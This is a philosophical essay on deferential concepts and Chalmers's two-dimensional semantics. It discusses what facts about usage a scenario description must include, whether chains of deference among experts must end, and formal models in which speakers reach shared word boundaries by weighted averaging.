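Much of usage is physical. The spoken word "arthritis" is a pattern of sound, and the written word is a row of nine letters. In his glossary, Chalmers includes both microphysical and macrophysical truths in the base, and by macrophysical truths he means truths about things of any size in the language of classical physics. The base therefore covers every sound a doctor makes and the swollen knee in front of her. It also covers what it is like for her patient to hear the diagnosis. A reasoner who knew all this could work out that the doctor said "arthritis" while examining the knee, even if no sentence in the base reported it.

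This fits what Chalmers requires of a complete description, which must imply the answer to every question but need not state each answer separately.

Chalmers's most direct remarks about usage concern names. Someone who knows nothing substantive about the logician Kurt Gödel could still work out that Gödel was a mathematician, given enough information about how her community has used the name and about the people involved. Chalmers says that this information may have to cover people's mental states and their use of certain names. It can include a term for the *name* "Gödel", which is a string of letters, without including a term for the man.

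Chalmers is describing information that would be enough for one particular truth here, so he isn't conceding that the base must list usage facts. To reach a general base, he removes terms from the language one at a time, whenever the truths that contain them follow from truths that don't. Terms for usage would be in the vocabulary at the start, and he could remove them if the usage facts follow from facts about sounds, behavior and experience.

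Facts about usage may not follow easily from a base description that leaves them out. A botanist who says "elm" while pointing at a beech may be joking, reading aloud or testing a student. Whether he applies the word to the tree, or the student accepts his correction, depends partly on what they believe and intend. A complete record of the botanist's experiences would help, since it would include his amusement if he were joking. Even so, the reasoner needs some *intentional truths*, truths about what people's thoughts are about, before she has any facts about usage in the relevant sense.

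Suppose the facts about physics and experience necessitate the facts about usage, but no amount of reasoning could derive the usage facts from them. Chalmers discusses a parallel case, the Continuum Hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that might be necessarily true even if nobody could know it a priori. A description of a world can be *ontologically complete*, meaning it necessitates every semantically neutral truth about that world and contains nothing superfluous, and still not settle the hypothesis a priori. The hypothesis would then have an indeterminate primary intension even at the actual world. Similarly, if usage facts could not be derived from the base, the receptionist's word "arthritis" would have no determinate extension at her own clinic. Chalmers argues that there are no such gaps between what the base necessitates and what can be derived from it. Anyone who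 disagrees would have to include usage facts in the base or give up the account of deferential concepts.

A base that included facts about usage could still be compact, because stating those facts requires only expressions such as "speaker", "applies" and "accepts correction", plus an alphabet for spelling the words people use.

Choosing which usage facts to list would be harder, because the reasoner needs different facts for each of the three kinds of deference that De Brabanter and Leclercq distinguish. If a speaker defers to a medical definition, the reasoner needs facts about doctors. If a speaker defers about "game", it needs facts about the whole community. For "water", it mostly needs to know which samples people had in mind and what they consist of. A full record of behavior and experience would cover all three cases, which is a practical reason to derive the usage facts rather than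 list them.

### Neutral vocabulary

The clinic example shows why Chalmers restricts canonical descriptions to semantically neutral words. Suppose the joints-only scenario is actual, so the receptionist's word "arthritis" applies to 70 patients. We want to describe the scenario in which doctors also apply the word to the thigh ailment, using sentences that are true of that scenario. If "true" means true when we consider the scenario as counterfactual, the description will include "70 patients have arthritis", although according to the theory her verdict should be 90. If it means true when we consider the scenario as actual, we need her primary intension to write the description, but we were going to use the description to define her primary intension.

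Chalmers avoids both problems because neutral expressions, such as "and", "friend", "philosopher", "cause" and "consciousness", work the same way whether we consider a world as actual or as counterfactual.

He adds indexicals by giving canonical descriptions the form "D, and I am D1, and now is D2", where D is a neutral description of the whole world and implies that exactly one individual is D1 and exactly one time is D2. This addition determines which experts a deferential speaker defers to. If Earth and Twin Earth are in the same galaxy, D covers the botanists on both planets. D1 might then identify Putnam partly as someone living among people who apply the string "elm" to trees with a certain DNA, so usage facts can help locate him as well as interpret him.

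Chalmers leaves a precise definition of neutrality to future research. He can't define a neutral expression as one that behaves the same whether we consider a world as actual or as counterfactual, because that would bring back the circle. He considers a test using *twins*, who are physical and phenomenal duplicates. An expression fails if a speaker's twin could use it with a different secondary intension, as with "water". Every neutral expression passes, but so do some others. Suppose someone introduces "L" as a rigid name for whatever her height is. Any twin has the same height, so "L" passes, yet what it picks out in counterfactual worlds depends on how tall she turns out to be. Chalmers therefore settles for the intuitive idea that the counterfactual extension of a neutral expression doesn't depend on how the actual world turns out. The obvious way to formalize this idea would presuppose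 the two-dimensional framework.

Deference makes it harder to test which words are suitable for describing a scenario. A person can defer about almost any word, including "philosopher" and "cause", and her twin in another community might then use it to refer to something else. If such uses counted, hardly any word would pass. Chalmers excludes them in his glossary, where he says that an expression is *Twin-Earthable* if some nondeferential utterance of it has a twin with a different extension.

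Restricting the base to neutral terms doesn't exclude semantic facts. "The doctors' word 'arthritis' refers to inflammation of the joints" contains the name of a string, a description of a condition and the verb "refers", all of which may well be neutral. We would need another reason to keep this sentence out of the base.

### Why listing reference is too easy

In *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, Chalmers distinguishes trivial and substantive versions of the thesis that once we know enough about the world, we know what "water" refers to. The thesis is trivial if "enough" may include facts about water stated as such. In the substantive version, the information must not contain the word "water" or any close cognate.

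Schroeter and Schroeter add a second restriction to keep internalism from being trivial. They say the description of a world must exclude both the target word or concept and any semantic or metasemantic information about it. Metasemantic information concerns what gives a word its reference. Without this restriction, a critic could say that the receptionist's understanding contributes almost nothing, because she would read in the description that experts use "arthritis" to refer to inflammation of the joints and conclude that arthritis is inflammation of the joints.

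The restriction makes sense if it allows the base description to include facts about how people understand and use a word, but not the further claim that those facts give the word a particular reference, which the reasoner has to work out herself. Excluding the facts about usage as well would seem to go too far, since who applies "arthritis" to what helps determine the word's reference. Schroeter and Schroeter themselves say that a deferential criterion responds to facts about how others understand and use a word.

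Chalmers seems more permissive. He says that the description of a scenario in which the speaker's community uses "bachelor" for horses will contain something like "My term 'bachelor' means horse". This is consistent with the restriction, because he lets canonical descriptions go beyond the basic vocabulary and include truths that the reasoner could have derived from the rest. To show that scrutability is substantive, one has to show that she would reach the same verdicts without those truths.

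Semantic facts matter more for a deferential speaker than for others. An ordinary speaker doesn't conclude from the sentence about "bachelor" and horses that bachelors are horses because, as Chalmers explains, she can't know a priori that the string "bachelor" means bachelor, or that it means anything at all. But someone who defers completely about "arthritis" can infer a priori from "the experts' word 'arthritis' refers to this condition" that "this condition is arthritis".

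For speakers who defer to experts about every word, a base that contained semantic facts could be trivial even with a tiny vocabulary. It would need only an alphabet, some way of identifying the experts and the word "true". It could then list every true sentence in the experts' language as true, and such a speaker could read off whatever she wanted to know. This is much like coding the whole state of the world into a single number, which Chalmers excludes.

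If scrutability is to explain how deferential concepts refer, the reasoner has to derive the experts' meanings too. A compromise would be to list in the base what the doctors' words refer to, but not what the receptionist's do. What her words refer to would still depend partly on her understanding, because she would have to decide which doctors to follow. But the reasoner would make no use of the doctors' understanding, and the base would need a separate entry for each of their words.

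### From usage to what the experts mean

Suppose doctors at the joints-only clinic have examined half of the 100 patients and applied "arthritis" to 36 of them, 35 with inflamed joints and one with only the thigh ailment. The reasoner knows this and must find the criterion K(w) that the doctors attach to the word. To do so, she has to decide whether the doctors misdiagnosed the thigh case or use the word to cover the thigh ailment too.

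Chalmers's theory lets the reasoner treat the doctor as she treats the receptionist. In *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, Chalmers ties the content of a thought to its inferential role, the judgments the thinker ought to make given various complete descriptions in basic terms. So the reasoner asks what the doctor should conclude about the thigh patient after learning everything about his tissues. If the answer is "not arthritis", the diagnosis was a mistake and the criterion is inflammation of the joints. She can then give the receptionist's verdict, 70.

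The word "should" makes this harder. People's actual dispositions include their errors, as when someone gets 68 + 57 wrong. Removing such errors requires an idealization that Chalmers describes as normative. The reasoner must therefore derive from the doctor's brain, behavior and experience which of her dispositions are correct by her own standards. Chalmers also says that the account takes implication for granted and needs a separate theory of the content of primitive concepts, which no further concepts explain. For those, he tentatively suggests that experience itself may be about things.

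Chalmers (2012) treats these matters as hard cases in a chapter of *Constructing the World* that has separate sections on intentional truths, social truths, deferential terms, names and metalinguistic truths, as well as on mathematics and morality. Heck reports that Chalmers argues in this chapter for *conditional* scrutability, which lets the reasoner rely on empirical background knowledge. The general argument from frontloading, which moves that knowledge into the antecedent, is then supposed to establish a priori scrutability in each case.

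Heck's objection to that argument is that the background knowledge may involve the same sort of concepts as the truth we want to derive. Heck calls this the *level-crossing problem*, and it is especially serious for semantic facts. Suppose the reasoner can interpret the doctors only if she already knows what they mean by "inflammation", or that a nod means agreement. Frontloading this knowledge produces a conditional that she can know a priori, but its antecedent now contains semantic facts, which the base was supposed to do without.

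Heck recalls an objection by Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker that "water is H2O" follows from PQTI only with background knowledge that the world is simple. An interpreter may similarly need to assume that people's words tend to refer to simple kinds, to conclude that "arthritis" means inflammation of the joints and not "inflammation of the joints or the condition in that patient's thigh". This assumption is about reference, so adding it to the antecedent would again put semantic information in the base.

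Chalmers answers the general problem with his Core Knowability Thesis, which holds that any ordinary knowable truth can be known from *core evidence*, meaning introspective evidence about one's own experiences and perceptual evidence about features such as shape and color. If core evidence and PQTI together imply what the doctors mean, and PQTI implies the core evidence, then PQTI alone implies what they mean. Heck challenges this thesis by objecting that the frontloading argument needs premises strong enough to establish a priori scrutability by themselves.

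Applied to language, the thesis says that someone could learn what the doctors mean starting only from experiences and perceived shapes, colors and sounds. Children do something like this, so it is plausible that it can be done, but they partly guess. Chalmers's notion of apriority requires conclusive justification, and he explicitly excludes conditionals from total evidence to the best explanation of it. If the reasoner only finds the most plausible interpretation of the doctors, her conclusion isn't a priori in his sense.

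A defender of the claim that usage settles reference a priori can say that the child guesses because she hears only a few uses, whereas the ideal reasoner knows every experience and disposition of everyone in the community. The reasoner has nothing left to guess if what the doctors mean consists in those experiences and dispositions. But if meaning depends on something more, knowing all of them could still leave two interpretations open. The claim therefore rests on a disputed theory of what it is to mean something.

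Chalmers suggests handling hard cases by accepting indeterminacy, idealizing the reasoner further, or expanding the base. Adding intentional truths to the base would preserve the receptionist's verdict. But it would also supply much of what the reasoner was supposed to work out about the doctors, so we would learn less from the result about how deferential concepts refer.

Talk of reference may also cause trouble. Chalmers prefers to state his thesis in terms of the truth of sentences, partly because it is unclear what words such as "number" and "symphony" refer to. The phrase "whatever the experts refer to as 'arthritis'" relies on reference. One could instead say that a condition is arthritis, for the receptionist, if and only if the experts' sentence "this is arthritis" would be true if they said it of that condition. The reasoner would still have to know what makes the experts' sentences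 true, but she wouldn't have to assign an object to every word.

### Understanding the base without deferring

So far the reasoner has understood the base perfectly. If she instead understood "charge" only as whatever physicists call "charge", she would have to find the physicists and interpret them to understand the base's claims about charge. But the base describes the physicists in terms of charge and other such properties, so she would already need to understand it to find them.

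In his 2002 blog post *Restricted deducibility and deferential understanding*, Schwarz reports Chalmers's response to this in correspondence. Chalmers holds that anything one could reasonably call non-deferential understanding of the fundamental truths would in principle be enough to deduce the large-scale physical facts, provided the fundamental truths include facts about experience and laws of nature. He regards these conditions as limits on his claim, not as assumptions he has to defend. Schwarz isn't sure that every kind of non-deferential understanding would be enough, but he finds counterexamples harder to construct once the conditions are in place.

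The restriction also appears in Chalmers's 2004 paper. The ideal language in which Chalmers describes scenarios must be *epistemically invariant*, which means that a sentence can't be a priori for one competent speaker and not for another. Deference violates this condition, since "If Neptune exists, it perturbs the orbit of Uranus" is a priori for Leverrier but not for his wife.

The reasoner might lack the required understanding of physics, since most people who talk about charge could say little about it. Chalmers suggests that a description in terms of space, time and causal connections might replace the physical vocabulary. Instead of using the word "charge", one would say that there is a property with a certain causal role. The reasoner would then need to understand "cause" and some logical words, and people seem less likely to defer to others about what these words mean.

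Schwarz's post casts doubt even on the logical words. In an example he takes from Brian Weatherson, someone might learn "if ... then" from two rules. She may assert "if p then q" when she can derive q from the supposition p, and she may infer q from p together with "if p then q". With these rules alone, she can't derive p from "if (if p then q), then p", but the inference is valid by the usual truth table. If p were false, "if p then q" would be true, so the premise would have a true antecedent and a false consequent and would be false.

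Weatherson's example seems to show that someone can understand a sentence without deferring and still be unable to derive what follows from it. Schwarz thinks the person in the example speaks an impoverished language of her own, in which the inference isn't valid. To share the public meaning, she would have to believe that what other people think about "if ... then" is relevant to what it means. Otherwise, showing her the truth table couldn't convince her, because she could reply that her two rules define the term.

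If understanding a public word always includes some deference, no one understands a base stated in a public language in the way Chalmers requires. Schwarz concludes that the restriction might then be rather severe, though perhaps not too severe, since he thinks a private language is possible. A defender could also say that a person may defer while learning a word and later understand it for herself. A logic student might first accept the truth table for "if ... then" on her teacher's authority and later see why it fits what she wants to say with those words. This seems right for logic, where she can check each line of the table, but it is harder to say what would count as no longer deferring to physicists about "charge".

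### Knowing a priori what experts call things

Without ever listening to a doctor, the receptionist can know a priori that if arthritis exists, the experts call it "arthritis", because this conditional only describes how she would decide what arthritis is. It doesn't imply that there are any doctors, or that any of them has ever used the word.

The a priori version of the sentence should say that the experts call the disease "arthritis" or used to. If the doctors renamed it last night, the receptionist would presumably say that they have a new name for arthritis, not that arthritis no longer exists.

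A deferential speaker's medical knowledge becomes empirical. Heck's *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority* discusses an example from Chalmers's *Constructing the World*, in which a patient, Bert, thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Bert's concept is deferential, so we have to consider worlds in which experts use "arthritis" for inflammation caused by rheumatoid disease. In such worlds Bert should reject "It is impossible to have arthritis in the thigh". The sentence therefore isn't analytic for Bert, although it is for his doctor. A critic who thinks that Bert and the doctor share a concept, as Burge does, will find this hard to accept. But it fits the way Bert learns something new when his doctor tells him what is, for her, a definition.

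A scenario without language is a harder test. Chalmers can't exclude it on the grounds that the receptionist is using words as she considers the scenario, since his notion of apriority excludes introspection, and he treats even "I am uttering now" as a posteriori. The base can describe such a scenario, and the "that's all" truth lets the reasoner conclude that the description hasn't left out a community of speakers.

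If the receptionist defers completely, her word "arthritis" applies to nobody in a scenario, considered as actual, where nobody has ever used the word. She should therefore accept "If nobody has ever used the word 'arthritis', there is no arthritis". This sounds wrong, even though she can still deny that the disease would not have existed if nobody had ever used the word. By the same reasoning, Putnam could know a priori that if there are elms, there are speakers.

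A defender can weaken the deference so that the receptionist follows the experts only where experts exist. The table shows how three versions of her understanding apply to the no-word scenario. The sentence in the last two columns is "If arthritis exists, the experts call it 'arthritis'".

| Her understanding of "arthritis" | Patients with arthritis | The sentence in this scenario | Is the sentence a priori for her? |
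|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the experts call "arthritis" | None | True | Yes |
| The same, but with no verdict if there are no experts | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | No |
| The same, but inflamed joints if there are no experts | 70 | False | No |

Each version therefore has both awkward results or neither. A sentence is a priori only if it is true at every scenario, so on any version where arthritis could exist without language, she cannot know a priori what the experts call it. The third version is probably closest to how most people understand "arthritis", since they know roughly which ailments it covers. On that version, her verdict still depends on usage wherever there are experts, so the base must include facts about usage.

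Putnam has less to rely on. If nobody had ever called anything "elm", he would be looking at two kinds of deciduous tree with nothing to connect his word with one rather than the other. It seems that he could then reach no verdict, not even that there are no elms, so the second version fits him better than the first.

### Other people's bachelors

If the description of a scenario includes facts about usage, it includes them for every word, even words about which nobody seems to defer. Heck argues that this undermines Chalmers's account of when a word changes its meaning. We might discover that most people reject "All bachelors are unmarried" because they, like the dictionaries, count any man as a bachelor, married or not, unless he and a partner have agreed to be sexually exclusive. Heck thinks it would then be rational to reject the sentence.

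Chalmers's test for change of meaning counts against the natural reply that someone who rejected the sentence would have changed what she means by "bachelor". The test uses *credence*, or degree of belief. When a rational person learns some evidence, her new credence in a sentence should equal the credence she previously gave it on the supposition of that evidence. If it doesn't, the sentence has changed its meaning for her. But Heck points out that we can already see that the sentence would deserve rejection if the discovery were made. The conditional credence before the discovery and the credence after it are both close to zero, so by Chalmers's test the meaning stays the same. The sentence is then not analytic by his standard, because there is possible evidence on which one should reject it.

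Heck also applies the argument to primary intensions. One can describe the social facts about "bachelor" in PQTI terms, and one should reject the sentence in a scenario with those facts, considered as actual. Similarly, if other people turned out to use "Hesperus" for the morning star, one should reject "Hesperus is sometimes visible in the evening". This case isn't entirely fanciful, since by Heck's own account, for many years Heck couldn't remember which name went with which star.

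Chalmers can't easily exclude facts about usage from scenarios. He can't exclude all facts about language, because he allows the discovery that the evening star and the morning star are distinct bodies, which would mean that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" refer to different things. He also can't exclude usage facts on the grounds that they determine meaning because, as Heck says, if we already knew which facts determine meaning, we wouldn't need Chalmers's account of when meaning changes. And excluding usage facts would deprive deferential speakers of the facts they rely on.

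A better reply is to leave the usage facts in and say that they matter only to speakers who defer. Someone who doesn't defer about "bachelor" would keep her belief that bachelors are unmarried, as the ordinary speaker kept her belief about tails. If she then adopts other people's usage, she uses the same sentence to express a different thought. Chalmers counts a sentence as a priori if the thought it expresses is a priori, and he says that his theory may really start from the apriority of thoughts.

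This reply protects the primary intension of "bachelor", but it doesn't rescue the test for change of meaning. The test was supposed to use only a person's credences in sentences, which look alike whether she is deferring or preparing to adopt a new usage. To tell the two apart, we have to know whether her present thought is about whatever other people call "bachelors". Facts about other people's usage can't settle that, because it depends on how she understands the word.

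## Whether chains of deference have to end

So far, the receptionist has borrowed a criterion for "arthritis" from doctors who had one. But the doctors may defer to rheumatologists about what the word covers, and the rheumatologists may defer to one another. If everyone's criterion mentions someone else's, it is unclear what K(w), the experts' criterion in scenario w, could be.

### The case for a stopping point

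Jerry Fodor thought that not everyone who has a concept could defer to others about its content. The blog post *Distributed Verification* (2016) quotes a passage from his book *Concepts* (1998), in which he argues that not all concepts can get their content from conventions of deference, because "deference has to stop somewhere". He says his own concept of an elm can be deferential only because the botanist's isn't.

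We can explain why Fodor's word "elm" applies to elms by pointing to the botanist. But if her word applies to elms only because a third person's does, and so on, each answer raises the same question about someone else, and nothing in the series explains why the word applies to elms and not beeches. Something other than deference therefore has to contribute to the word's content. Fodor's remark about the botanist implies the stronger claim that some particular person uses the word without deferring at all. The contribution might instead come from many people who each defer to some extent.

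In *Deferential Concepts*, Recanati (2000) defends the more demanding claim. On his account, a deferential concept is "whatever x means by σ", and it has no content if x means nothing by σ. According to his Groundedness Thesis, a deferential use needs a chain of deference that leads to someone who uses the word without deferring. He infers this from the claim that deferential uses are parasitic. The student's use of "synecdoche" depends on the teacher's, but not vice versa. If dependence always runs one way, and anyone who depends on the teacher also depends on the people she depends on, then no chain can return to where it began. Since a community has finitely many members, every chain must end with someone. The inference is valid, but experts who depend on one another would violate the premise that dependence always runs one way.

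A chain can also end without giving a word any content. Thuns borrows Woodfield's example of a religious sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened" beings, although not even their guru understands the phrase. If the guru defers to nobody, the chain ends with him, but he has no criterion to pass on.

### Experts who rely on one another

Woodfield (2000), in *Reference and deference*, asks whether deference could go on forever. He criticizes two theories that rule this out, including Recanati's. He argues that the processes these theories describe do have to stop, but that they are not ordinary deferring. People normally defer for a reason, and a rational person is always disposed to defer if there is a good reason to. A modest expert may defer to a greater expert, and even the greatest expert may meet someone with better evidence.

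As Thuns explains, Woodfield has in mind scientists working together on a disease. One of them defers to two colleagues for some reasons, and they defer to her for others. Even if she stops deferring to them, a fourth scientist may arrive with new evidence and change who relies on whom. Such a group could go on deferring in a circle, with nobody able to use the disease's name completely non-deferentially.

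Widespread deference doesn't always produce circles like this. *Disagreement and Deference* (Friend and Ludlow 2003) presents a dialogue in which a character, Calliope, imagines seven castaways, each the only expert in one field. The others defer to Ginger about fashion terms, to the Professor about scientific terms and to the Skipper about nautical terms. Everyone on the island defers to someone, but the Professor doesn't defer about "quark". Fodor's argument has to be about one word at a time, and deference about each word on the island stops with one person.

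Deference may never stop so neatly in a real community. Schroeter and Schroeter cite Burge for the point that even the most expert speakers are arguably disposed to consider communal use when they determine exactly what their words refer to. Suppose a botanist has always excluded a certain hybrid from the elms, and then learns that every other botanist includes it. She might well change her mind about what "elm" covers, even if she has learned nothing new about the hybrid. Her concept is then partly deferential, although she knows more about elms than almost anyone.

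Recanati replies to Woodfield with a distinction he takes from Keith Donnellan. Most people can pick out ordinary samples of water and distinguish them from gin or olive oil, relying on chemists only for its underlying nature, whereas Putnam can't pick out even ordinary elms. The Groundedness Thesis applies only to people in Putnam's position. If the chemists deferred to other chemists indefinitely, "water" would still refer, because ordinary speakers can identify the samples whose nature settles its extension. But if everyone were like Putnam, "elm" would refer to no particular tree.

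This answers the example of the scientists well, since they can presumably all recognize typical cases of the disease and rely on one another only for its nature. It handles Burge's point less well, because people can also accept correction about which samples are typical. Recanati comes close to acknowledging this when he discusses another of Woodfield's objections, which is that if a learner starts with a concept that puts the word in mental quotation marks, as Recanati's operator does, it is hard to see how she could gradually drop them. Recanati answers that a public word is itself a deferential concept, which the learner comes to associate with another concept, such as "that type of tree", and that the two then merge into a new one. He admits that he doesn't know how to describe the merging, but he has no doubt that it can be gradual.

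If merging is gradual, many people's concepts are partly deferential and partly not. On the Groundedness Thesis, a word refers only if someone uses it non-deferentially, which seems to imply that a word has no reference in a community where everyone's concept is mixed. That is hard to believe if each person can recognize some elms and accepts correction about others.

### Being ready to defer

Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish being disposed to defer from actually deferring. A botanist may be ready to give up her test for elms if a better botanist shows her a good reason. As long as nobody does, she applies her own test, and a chain of deference that runs from Putnam to her ends with her. Woodfield's claim about rational people is about their dispositions, so Fodor could accept it and still hold that every chain of actual deference ends.

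A two-dimensionalist can't ignore unused dispositions so easily, because a primary intension covers every scenario, including those in which the botanist would have reason to defer. Suppose her criterion is her own test, unless a colleague gives her good reason to adopt his. At a scenario where no colleague does, her test determines which trees are elms. If a colleague does and has his own test, his test determines it. A problem arises only at a scenario where each defers to the other. Her word "elm" can therefore have a determinate extension at the actual world but none at a scenario of that kind.

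Perhaps two sensible people couldn't end up in that position. Harvey, another character in Friend and Ludlow's dialogue, argues that people need a reason to defer to one person rather than another. He can't defer to Fonzie rather than Ralph about "cool", for example, unless he has compared their conceptions of coolness and found a reason to prefer Fonzie's. If that is right, anyone who defers already knows something about how other people apply the word.

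Calliope answers that evolution might have equipped people to recognize medical experts by their pointy heads and legal experts by their six fingers, and to follow them without reflection. Harvey denies that this would be deference, since people who couldn't say why they followed someone would not be answering to any norm. But a loop could arise whether or not we call this deference. Two people with pointy heads might each wait for the other to say what "arthritis" covers. Good reasons to defer wouldn't necessarily help them, because each could have excellent evidence that the other is reliable about medicine without learning from it whether the word covers ailments of the thigh.

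### Two speakers and one boundary

Schroeter and Schroeter remark in a note that if someone defers to a group that takes her criterion into account, the deference is circular and no reference will be determined. A small model with invented numbers illustrates when this is true.

Two speakers, A and B, use the word "deep" for snow, and each needs a boundary in centimeters. On their own, A would set the boundary at 10 and B would set it at 20. Let a and b be the boundaries they end up with. The table compares four ways of arriving at them.

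| How they set the boundary | Equations | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copies B, who uses her own boundary | a = b, b = 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Each only copies the other | a = b, b = a | any value | the same value |
| Each gives half weight to their own boundary and half to the other's result | a = 5 + b/2, b = 10 + a/2 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Both repeatedly average their current values, starting from 10 and 20 | new a = new b = (a + b)/2 | 15 | 15 |

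The top row is Fodor's picture, with B as the botanist. Schroeter and Schroeter are right about the next row. Boundaries of 3, 15 and 400 centimeters satisfy the equations equally well, so the two criteria don't settle which snow is deep. An ideal reasoner who knew only these criteria would reach no verdict, and "this snow is deep" would be indeterminate at the scenario.

The third row is also circular, since a and b depend on each other, but it has exactly one solution. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = 10 + a/4, so a is about 13.3 and b is about 16.7. A reasoner who knew the two starting boundaries and the weights could calculate both values. The remark about circular deference therefore holds when speakers contribute nothing of their own, but "taking someone's criterion into account" also covers cases where they contribute a great deal.

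Even a tiny contribution from each speaker is enough to fix the boundaries. If each gives 90% of the weight to the other's result, the boundaries are 14.7 and 15.3. At 99% they are 14.97 and 15.03. Every shared value becomes a solution again only at 100%. An expert can thus respect communal use as much as Burge suggests without leaving her word empty. However, the two speakers' boundaries still don't quite match. With equal weights, snow 15 centimeters deep is deep for A but not for B, although each defers to the other.

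In the last row the speakers do come to agree on 15, but only because of where they started. Each is now ready to follow the other, and that readiness would fit 14 just as well, so explaining the number requires knowing the history of their conversation. The result of pure copying also depends on history if the copying happens in steps. If B copies A on Monday and A copies B on Tuesday, both end up with 10. If A copies first, both end up with 20. If they copy each other at the same moment, they exchange boundaries and still disagree. The order in which speakers defer can therefore settle what their standing policies of deference leave open.

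Mutual dependence can also produce a system with no solution. Suppose parents call cool whatever their children call cool, and children refuse to call anything cool if their parents do. Then the question of whether a jacket is cool has no stable answer, because each group's verdict changes the other's.

We can state the condition for a determinate result in a larger group. Let speaker i have her own boundary c_i, to which she gives weight k_i, and let her give weight w_ij to speaker j's result. No weight is negative, and each speaker's weights add up to 1. Her boundary is then

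x_i = k_i c_i + Σ_j w_ij x_j

In a finite group, these equations have exactly one solution if and only if each speaker either gives some weight to her own boundary or is connected to someone who does, through a chain in which each person gives weight to the next. This condition resembles the Groundedness Thesis but is weaker, because the person the chain reaches may also defer to others.

So if everyone defers, a word can have determinate reference only if something other than deference helps fix it. For A and B, this was a starting boundary. For "water" it is a set of samples, and for a name it may be a causal history that leads back to a baptism. On the binding model, which interprets a whole tradition of use together, no single speaker has to come first, but the tradition's causal history still helps fix reference. A two-dimensionalist can include the same history in the description of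 a scenario. If the receptionist defers to how doctors have used "arthritis" up to now, and those doctors defer to how their teachers used it, the apparent loop becomes a chain that runs back to the people who introduced the word.

### The three chiefs

Averaging makes sense for "deep" but not for words like "elm", because no tree is halfway between an elm and a beech in the way that 15 is halfway between 10 and 20. People have to combine their contributions to such words differently. *Distributed Verification* gives the example of a tribe with three chiefs. Everyone agrees that an animal has property P only if it looks one way to Chief A, another way to Chief B and a third way to Chief C. When someone asks about an animal, Chief A says that it has P if the other two don't object. Chief B says that it has P if Chief C doesn't object, and Chief C nods.

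The chiefs have settled the question, though each of them relied on the others in using the word. The post contrasts this with Woodfield's argument that a group of experts might keep deferring to one another and never settle whether something has the property.

One objection to the example is that if everyone knows the rule about how the animal must look to each chief, then everyone already understands what it takes to have P. The chiefs rely on one another only to find out whether the animal meets the rule, so their deference is epistemic rather than semantic. To make it semantic, we can suppose that each chief knows only his own test and trusts that the other two have tests of their own. Nobody can then state the criterion, but the tribe still has one, and a reasoner who knew what all three chiefs were disposed to say could work out which animals have P.

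The result also depends on what the chiefs tell each other. When Chief B objects, he reports the result of his own test. Suppose instead that each chief approved an animal only if it passed his test and the other two also approved it. If an animal passed all three tests, the chiefs could consistently all approve it, since each would have the approvals he needed, or all withhold approval, since each would lack them. The tests would exclude some animals but leave the rest undecided. So even if everyone makes a non-deferential contribution, the result may not be determinate.

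Recanati could say that the three chiefs together are the x in "whatever x means by σ", since he allows x to be a community. Thuns considers a similar reply for technical terms, that the speaker might defer to the combined knowledge of the best experts, or to a common body of knowledge, parts of which could be recorded in books without anyone knowing them. Such replies keep the wording of the Groundedness Thesis but make it much weaker, because Recanati's original idea was that someone in the community has mastered the concept, and nobody in the tribe has.

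### Consensus by averaging

In 1984, the philosopher Keith Lehrer applied a model of consensus that he had developed with the mathematician Carl Wagner to communal meaning. In the model, each member of a group weights everyone's opinions, including her own, by how much she respects their judgment. She then replaces her opinion with the weighted average, and the group repeats this step until the opinions converge.

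The snow example is the simplest case of averaging, but the weights can be less even. Suppose A gives 60% of the weight to himself and 40% to B, while B gives 80% to herself and 20% to A. If their boundaries start at 10 and 20, they move to 14 and 18, then to 15.6 and 17.2, and approach 16.7. B's starting boundary counts twice as much as A's in the final one because he gives her twice the weight she gives him. A speaker can therefore have the authority of an expert even if no rule names her as one. But if a group consists of two circles whose members give no weight to anyone outside their own circle, the procedure may produce two different boundaries.

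Adrienne Lehrer's *A theory of meaning* (2012) summarizes a formal account, developed with Keith Lehrer, of how idiolects, the languages of individual speakers, are related to dialects and communal languages as people continually influence one another. Experts are one influence among several. The Lehrers use vectors as an analogy for the different and sometimes competing forces that shape what a word means in context.

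Schramm (2012), in *Some comments on Lehrer semantics*, doubts that a communal language exists apart from its speakers. He thinks that what the Lehrers call communal languages are collections of similar idiolects, together with each speaker's hypotheses about how others speak. He adds that this view would free us from sterile debates about the "true" meanings of words while keeping ordinary communication possible. In the snow example, a boundary of 15 for both speakers would fit the idea of a communal meaning, while boundaries of 13.3 and 16.7 would fit Schramm's view. A and B could still talk about the weather without much trouble if their boundaries differed in this way.

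For some disagreements, an average is the wrong kind of answer. In *Rational Consensual Procedure*, Braaten defends Jürgen Habermas's view that people should reach consensus by argument. She argues that if Lehrer and Wagner mean judgments of respect to replace discussion of the standards behind people's positions, their procedure ignores some of the available information, and nobody is committed to the resulting average. In the dispute about genes, for example, no biologist would settle on four and a half because one count gave five and another gave four; biologists have to discuss what they want the word "gene" for.

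Averaging also presupposes a group, and it is often hard to say where one linguistic community ends and another begins. Lassiter (2008), in *Semantic Externalism, Language Variation, and Sociolinguistic Accommodation*, describes the Indo-Aryan languages, spoken from Assam to Afghanistan. People in neighboring villages speak slightly differently but understand each other, while people from distant villages may not. If villagers only averaged with their neighbors, all the differences would eventually disappear.

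Giving deference only half the weight works better here. Suppose three villages in a row initially draw the boundary of some word at 10, 20 and 30, and each gives half the weight to its own initial boundary and half to the average of its neighbors' final boundaries. The final boundaries are then 15, 20 and 25. Deference narrows the differences, but the boundary still shifts gradually from one end of the row to the other, with no point where one community stops.

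Lassiter proposes that individuals' sociolinguistic dispositions determine communal languages, and that these languages depend on the groups people identify with. If so, a concept such as "whatever the relevant community calls X" picks out a community partly through the speaker's own sense of where she belongs, which other people can't supply just by using the word.

### Deferring to the future

In a finite group, a chain of deference that never ends must eventually return to someone it has already passed through, but a chain that runs through time might go on forever without repeating anyone. If each generation adopted the next generation's boundary for "deep", and there were always a next generation, every value would again satisfy the equations. If each generation instead gave half the weight to its own boundary and half to the next generation's result, the present generation would get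 a definite result, provided that all the boundaries stayed within some fixed range. Its own boundary would count for a half, the next generation's for a quarter, the one after that for an eighth, and so on.

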